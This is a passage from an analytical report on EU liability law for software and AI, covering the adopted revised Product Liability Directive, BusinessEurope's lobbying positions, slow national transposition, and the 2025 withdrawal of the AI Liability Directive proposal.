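Beyrer's appeal failed. On 12 March 2024 the Parliament approved the deal by 543 votes to 6, with 58 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament approves interinstitutional agreement on revision of product liability directive*, 2024). The new law, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, entered into force on 8 December 2024.

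The table compares the Commission's proposal and BusinessEurope's April 2023 demands with the final text of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024).

| Subject | Proposal | BusinessEurope's demand | Adopted directive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone software | A product, however supplied | Exclude it, along with software as a service | A product, including software as a service | Refused |
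| AI | All AI systems | High-risk systems only | All AI systems, as software | Refused |
| Open source | Non-commercial software exempt, in a recital | Put the exemption in an article | Exempt under Article 2(2) | Met |
| Types of damage | Death, injury (including psychological harm), property and data; no €500 threshold | Material losses only; clearer limits on data and psychological harm; doubts about dropping the threshold | Same main types, but no data used for professional purposes; non-material losses if national law allows; no threshold | Partly met |
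| Disclosure | Necessary and proportionate evidence, if the claim is plausible | Specific, readily available documents; more safeguards | Same basic test; defendants can also request evidence | Partly met |
| Presumptions | Rebuttable presumptions of defect and causation | Narrower conditions, such as severe damage in complex cases | Rebuttable presumptions kept without those limits | Refused |
| Time limits | Three years to sue; liability ends after 10 years, or 15 for injuries slow to appear | Keep 10 years as the norm; accept 15 for slow injuries | Three years to sue; 10 years, or 25 for slow injuries | Partly met |
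| Transposition | 12 months | At least two years | 24 months | Met |

BusinessEurope did better on the details of software than on the basic definition. The final directive narrowed "related service" by tightening the test of control. A service now meets that test only if the manufacturer supplies it, or authorises or consents to its supply, and recommending a brand is not enough. Internet access does not count as a related service. If a small software firm's code goes into a larger company's product, the two can agree that the larger company will not seek repayment from the small firm after compensating a victim, but the victim can still sue either of them.

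The directive also resolves some of BusinessEurope's questions about damage. Psychological harm must be medically recognised and certified, affect the person's general state of health, and be serious enough that it could require treatment. Compensation for data covers destruction or corruption but not leaks, and destroyed or corrupted files do not automatically count as a loss if the owner can restore them free of charge. The claim of the Bulgarian who lost files from a faulty hard disk would now concern a listed type of damage, but he would face the same problems of proof.

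Lawmakers firmly rejected BusinessEurope's position on learning systems. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm from that behaviour. This largely removes the doubt that the 2018 evaluation raised about autonomous robots. A manufacturer also cannot escape liability by showing that a defect appeared after sale if the defect came from software or updates still under the manufacturer's control.

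The disclosure rules partly met BusinessEurope's concerns. Under the recitals, courts should avoid "non-specific searches for information", which addresses its complaint about fishing expeditions, and national law determines how specific a request must be. But a defendant may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying evidence it already has, which goes beyond the "readily" available documents in BusinessEurope's amendment. As in the AI proposal, the special protective measures cover only trade secrets.

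Article 10 keeps the general burden of proof on the claimant, so Beyrer's phrase "reversed burden of proof" was an overstatement, but the presumptions are generous. In a complex case, the claimant must argue that proof is excessively difficult, but she does not have to prove that difficulty or explain how an AI system works. If she shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume one unless the defendant rebuts the presumption. Lawmakers also dropped the Commission's proposed requirement that she rely on "sufficiently relevant evidence". BusinessEurope had asked for a legal test for "obvious malfunction", but lawmakers gave only an example, a glass bottle that explodes in normal use.

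Beyrer was right that the directive contains no new safeguards against litigation funders. Like the AI proposal, it also lets someone sue on a claim acquired by contract from an injured person. However, the 2020 directive on representative actions already covered such actions under the 1985 law, and its safeguards also apply to representative actions under the new directive.

### Transposition by December 2026

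Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, but progress has been slow. By late May 2025, only the Netherlands, Sweden and Finland had taken active steps, according to *Transposition Time*, an update by the law firm CMS. CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* reported that the first country adopted its law around the start of 2026. France and Spain had not begun the legislative process by the end of 2025, and HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* described delays there as realistic. Italy had authorised its government to act but had not published a draft.

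Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only about a third of member states had published draft bills by June 2026, six months before the deadline. Drafts still have to pass through parliament, so many countries are likely to be late. BusinessEurope's warning that a year was too short for national legislation looks justified. Until a late country passes its law, an injured person there generally cannot invoke the directive itself against a private company. Once the deadline has passed, however, national courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible.

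The new rules apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had 9 December, so neither the old directive nor the new one covered products first sold on that day. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May. An app released before the cut-off stays under the 1985 rules, which are unclear about software. A later update could bring it under the new rules if it changes the app substantially, because the directive treats a substantially modified product as new.

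## From the call for withdrawal to the formal end, 2024 to 2025

The AI Liability Directive proposal moved much more slowly than the product liability reform. The Parliament and the Council set it aside until they had adopted the AI Act, which was the order BusinessEurope had asked for in 2023. In July 2024 the Commission sent them a version updated to match the Act's wording, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a public timeline of the file. This dealt with BusinessEurope's complaint about unsettled definitions. But by then the Parliament and the Council had also agreed to extend strict liability to software, so critics could ask why the EU still needed a second liability law.

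### Negotiations after the AI Act

The Parliament's legal affairs committee, which was in charge of the proposal, asked the Parliament's research service to supplement the Commission's impact assessment. The service published its study on 19 September 2024 and, unlike BusinessEurope, wanted a wider law. It proposed covering general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, as well as other "high-impact" systems and ordinary software. It also discussed combining fault-based and strict liability, and recommended moving to a regulation on software liability. A regulation applies directly in every member state, so it could have reduced the national differences that BusinessEurope disliked. But the change would in effect have meant starting again with a larger law.

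The Euronews journalist Cynthia Kroet reported in *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission* that, according to the study, there was also a risk that large language models such as ChatGPT would fall outside product liability law. The revised directive covers software in general, so any gap is more likely to concern the kind of harm a chatbot causes, such as harm from a false accusation or bad financial advice, than whether the chatbot is a product.

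National governments were meanwhile still discussing the basics. Hungary, which chaired the Council's meetings in the second half of 2024, set out the open questions in the Council of the European Union's *Presidency Discussion Paper on the AI Liability Directive Proposal* (2024), written for a meeting of national officials on 11 November. Hungary asked whether the officials agreed with Article 3's main addition to product liability law, letting people obtain evidence before they sue. In most member states the losing party usually pays the legal costs, so someone who sues the wrong company first may have to pay that company's lawyers.

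Some government comments suggested that the AI Act, especially its EU database of AI systems, would be enough to identify the liable company. A database can help a claimant find out who supplied a system, but it cannot show whether the supplier or the company using the system made the mistake. Hungary also asked whether the proposal should copy the disclosure and trade secret rules in the revised Product Liability Directive.

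The governments' main complaints about Article 4 were that it was complex and its concepts unclear. Hungary responded with a much shorter draft. It dropped the distinction between high-risk and other AI systems, and the list of AI Act breaches a claimant could rely on. It also removed the reference to a duty of care, and took the words "reasonably likely" out of the test of whether the defendant's fault had influenced the system's output. The draft would have let governments exempt people who used AI privately. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage.

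Under Hungary's draft, the neighbour in the irrigation pump example would no longer have had to convince the court that the link between the dirty sensor and the pumping was excessively difficult to prove. Providers of high-risk systems would have lost the exception for claimants with access to enough evidence, which BusinessEurope had welcomed in 2023. BusinessEurope had wanted the presumption to cover only high-risk systems, but the draft applied it to all systems on the same terms. Companies that shared BusinessEurope's concerns therefore had more reason to prefer no directive.

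The Parliament was divided too. Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party, led the legal affairs committee's work on the proposal. He had drafted the Parliament's 2020 resolution, which called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish member of the European Conservatives and Reformists, opposed the proposal and was drafting the internal market committee's opinion on it. Members of the legal affairs committee disagreed about the need for common rules at a discussion on 5 December 2024. Voss nevertheless planned to publish a draft report in June 2025, and a vote of the whole Parliament was expected in February 2026.

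### The coalition's statement and BusinessEurope's list

On 29 January 2025, the day before the legal affairs committee's hearing on the proposal, twelve associations published *Industry Coalition Calls for Withdrawal of AI Liability Directive* (2025). They included AmCham EU, DOT Europe, the software industry group BSA, and groups for drug companies and medical technology firms. Orgalim and APPLiA, which had signed the October 2023 statement on product liability with BusinessEurope, also took part.

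The coalition mainly argued that the EU should first apply and test the revised Product Liability Directive, which had entered into force only the month before. This was reasonable for claims that both laws would cover. But the new product rules would not apply to any product until December 2026, so testing them in court would take years. Testing them would also reveal little about claims that product liability law excludes.

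The associations also pointed to the AI Act, the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and other EU laws, most of which companies had yet to implement. They feared that another law would raise costs and discourage investment in AI. They added that many national liability laws already cover AI. That is correct, but the proposal was meant to help people who sue under those laws and cannot get the evidence they need.

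In a footnote, the coalition wrote that the Parliament's research service had "confirmed" the absence of evidence of a clear legal gap. It then described a much narrower finding from an initial appraisal, in which the service had noted that the Commission's impact assessment was unclear about how the proposal would interact with other laws, including product liability law. That is a good reason to ask for a better assessment, but it does not confirm that there is no gap. The coalition did not mention the service's September 2024 study, which had recommended broader rules.

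The coalition's concern that the directive could disrupt agreements between companies dividing liability along a supply chain was also weak. The proposal dealt with claims outside contract, typically by an injured person with no contract. Companies could still have agreed among themselves who would bear the cost, although some might have wanted to renegotiate.

BusinessEurope did not sign, but the Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic did. The Czech confederation also has a copy of BusinessEurope's January 2025 list of regulatory burdens on its website. It signed only for itself, so its signature is not evidence of BusinessEurope's position.

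BusinessEurope had published that list, *Reducing Regulatory Burden to Restore the EU's Competitive Edge* (2025), a week earlier, on 22 January. It contains 68 complaints about EU laws, with suggested remedies, and mentions neither the AI Liability Directive nor the revised Product Liability Directive. Its digital chapter has four items, on overlapping duties to report cyber incidents, unsafe products on online marketplaces, the AI Act's high-risk category and late technical standards for radio equipment.

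The omission is notable because BusinessEurope asked the Commission to withdraw other pending proposals, including those on late payments, traineeships and a tax allowance for companies that raise equity. It was also still concerned about litigation, and wanted the EU's supply chain due diligence law to include safeguards against "frivolous litigation" and regulation of third-party litigation funding, much as it had demanded for product liability in 2023.

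BusinessEurope did not call for the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive in any of its three lists of burdens from 2025, or in its public reaction to the Commission's work programme that February. It may have done so in a meeting or another letter, but on this record it would be wrong to attribute the coalition's demand to BusinessEurope. In April 2023, it had asked lawmakers to change the proposal and not to abandon it.

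### The announcement of 11 February 2025

On 11 February the Commission listed the proposal in its 2025 work programme among those it planned to withdraw. It cited "no foreseeable agreement" and said it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach. Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič told reporters that some of the listed proposals had been stuck for many years and that the Commission seriously doubted they would progress in 2025. Kroet reported that he also called the list an invitation to debate. The Commission could be persuaded to keep the proposal if the Parliament and the Council showed that they could do extensive work on it over the next year.

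The Commission was predicting that the proposal would not be agreed, since neither the Parliament nor the Council had yet voted on it. Much of the delay came from waiting for the AI Act. Poland, which took over the Council presidency in January 2025, had expressed interest in continuing, and Voss had a timetable and had just begun consulting industry. But the Commission had reason to doubt that an agreement would follow, because governments had not settled whether to allow disclosure before a lawsuit, and the two committees in the Parliament were moving toward opposing positions.

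The journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see EU's AI liability law dropped*, reported a more political explanation. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, had pushed strongly for the withdrawal as part of a wider effort to simplify rules for business, while Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for the proposal, was not fully committed to defending it. This helps explain why the Commission did not wait for Voss's draft report, due four months later.

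Others pointed to pressure from the United States. Vice President JD Vance had criticised the EU's approach to AI regulation at the AI Action Summit in Paris, which ended on the day of the announcement. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), an analysis by Cristina Frattone, suggests that American opposition may have influenced the Commission but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. The Commission prepares its work programme well in advance, so the speech alone is unlikely to have put the proposal on the withdrawal list, though earlier American pressure could have mattered.

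It is equally hard to show that the industry coalition caused the withdrawal. Its statement appeared only 13 days before the announcement and urged policymakers to "support the withdrawal", which may mean that the idea was already under discussion. The most convincing explanation, which combines the Commission's stated reason with Bertuzzi's report, is that the Commission withdrew the proposal because of its new focus on simplification and could justify doing so by the slow negotiations.

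BusinessEurope responded publicly to the work programme as a whole. In its statement *European Commission Work Programme 2025*, Markus Beyrer welcomed the plans for simplification but warned that they might not outweigh the impact of 123 legislative proposals still pending. He asked for a burden-reduction programme with clear milestones. He did not mention AI liability or the planned withdrawal, so his statement is not evidence that he supported the withdrawal.

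### The gaps in product liability law

Voss called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake". He warned of "a Wild West approach to AI liability that benefits only Big Tech", and said that 27 national legal systems would suffocate European start-ups and smaller companies. He also pointed out that liability rules, unlike the AI Act, affect a company only if its AI causes harm.

BusinessEurope had raised the same concern about differing national laws in 2023, when it asked for full harmonisation. The proposal offered only minimum harmonisation and, as Verfassungsblog points out, left national definitions of fault and damage in place, so companies would still have needed expert advice on each country's law. The analysis concludes that the withdrawal hurts victims more than businesses.

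On 7 April 2025 a group of civil society organisations sent Virkkunen and McGrath their *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (2025). The organisations accepted that the proposal could be improved, but asked the Commission to start work immediately on new rules. They wanted these to include at least some form of liability without fault, because most people would find it very hard or impossible to prove that an AI operator had done something wrong.

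The organisations identified two gaps in the revised Product Liability Directive. It does not allow claims against the deployer of an AI system, such as a bank that uses another company's software, and it does not cover discrimination. Both criticisms are broadly correct, although a deployer that builds or substantially modifies a system can count as its manufacturer. If a bank's credit-scoring system rejects an applicant because of her ethnic origin, she cannot use the directive to claim compensation for discrimination from either the bank or the developer. She has to rely on other EU or national law, and the withdrawn proposal could have helped her get evidence for a fault-based claim.

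Verfassungsblog adds purely financial losses, infringements of personality rights and damage to property used for business to the list of gaps. It also mentions the development risk defence, which the revised directive keeps. The AI Act does not fill these gaps. It gives individuals the right to an explanation of certain decisions and to complain to an authority, but no right to compensation.

Access to information also varies between national courts. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice protected a private company's credit-scoring formula as a trade secret. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that an automated system for detecting welfare fraud violated the right to private life. The cases are not directly comparable because they involved different kinds of defendant and different legal questions, but they show how much can depend on the court and the law behind a claim.

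The civil society letter gave the example of someone who loses welfare benefits because of an automated risk assessment. The example also shows a weakness in the withdrawn proposal, which excluded AI that only gives advice. The directive might not have covered the case if an official made the decision, even one who routinely followed the system's score. According to Verfassungsblog, courts could have avoided this result by drawing on *Schufa*, an EU Court of Justice judgment on credit scoring, and arguing that a decision is not truly human if the AI system has substantially shaped it. That would have depended on judges accepting the argument.

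The organisations also argued that AI liability rules would simplify the law, because one set of rules would replace 27 and companies would have no new duties before selling a product. This argument is stronger for the new law they wanted than for the old proposal, which would have left most national liability rules in place.

### The formal withdrawal and BusinessEurope's later papers

The February announcement did not legally end the proposal, and the internal market committee continued to examine it. According to Agence Europe's *In European Parliament, directive on artificial intelligence liability given fragile reprieve*, Złotowski was in the unusual position of drafting an opinion on a text he strongly opposed keeping. In May 2025 the committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, and asked the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting it. The Commission formally withdrew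 the proposal through a notice in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October 2025.

BusinessEurope published *Simplifying the EU Digital Rulebook* (2025) in July, while the proposal was still formally pending. The paper asked the Commission to narrow or withdraw a proposal on sharing financial data, but made no such request about AI liability. It cited the revised Product Liability Directive only as one of several laws that define a product differently. To address this, it suggested a common glossary and a task force to align existing laws. It did not ask lawmakers to take stand-alone software out of the directive again.

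The July paper also contained a new request on liability. EU cybersecurity laws require companies to notify the authorities of certain incidents and weaknesses. BusinessEurope wanted the law to state that a company is not liable for damage that occurs after it has notified them, because it no longer has sole control of the information. That reasoning supports an exemption for damage caused by a leak at the authority, but the suggested wording is broader. If a manufacturer reported a flaw in a smart lock on Monday and burglars exploited the flaw on Wednesday, the manufacturer could argue that it owed nothing, even if the authority had kept the report secret and the flaw was the manufacturer's own mistake.

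In December, BusinessEurope added 44 proposals in a second paper with the same title as the January list, *Reducing Regulatory Burden to Restore the EU's Competitive Edge* (2025). The paper again named neither liability directive, but it returned to the burden of proof in other areas. BusinessEurope objected to a rule that makes sellers of digital content prove, for one year after a one-off supply, that the content was not defective from the start. It asked the Commission to collect evidence on whether the rule's benefits justify its cost. It also wanted to stop the burden of proof in equal pay cases from shifting automatically to employers that follow certain collective agreements.

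BusinessEurope's December comments on the GDPR echoed its earlier warnings about fishing expeditions. It complained that people were using their right to see their personal data "as leverage in litigation to obtain evidence", for instance in employment disputes, and suggested that companies could refuse abusive requests. In 2023 it had argued that the GDPR and other laws made strict liability for stand-alone software unnecessary. Restricting access requests could make the GDPR less useful as an alternative to strict liability, because a person who suspects that an algorithm has treated her unlawfully may have few other ways to find out what data it used.

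In January, BusinessEurope (2026) combined the three lists, largely as first published, into an "Omnibook" of almost 140 suggestions. Later in 2026, in recommendations for Ireland's Council presidency, it repeated its call for "an immediate moratorium on all new regulatory burdens", as Agence Europe reported. If BusinessEurope counts liability rules as a regulatory burden, the moratorium would also rule out a replacement for the AI Liability Directive, including a harmonised fault-based law of the kind it supported in principle in 2023. The Commission had left open whether to make a new proposal, but as of April 2026 the European Parliament's timeline listed none.
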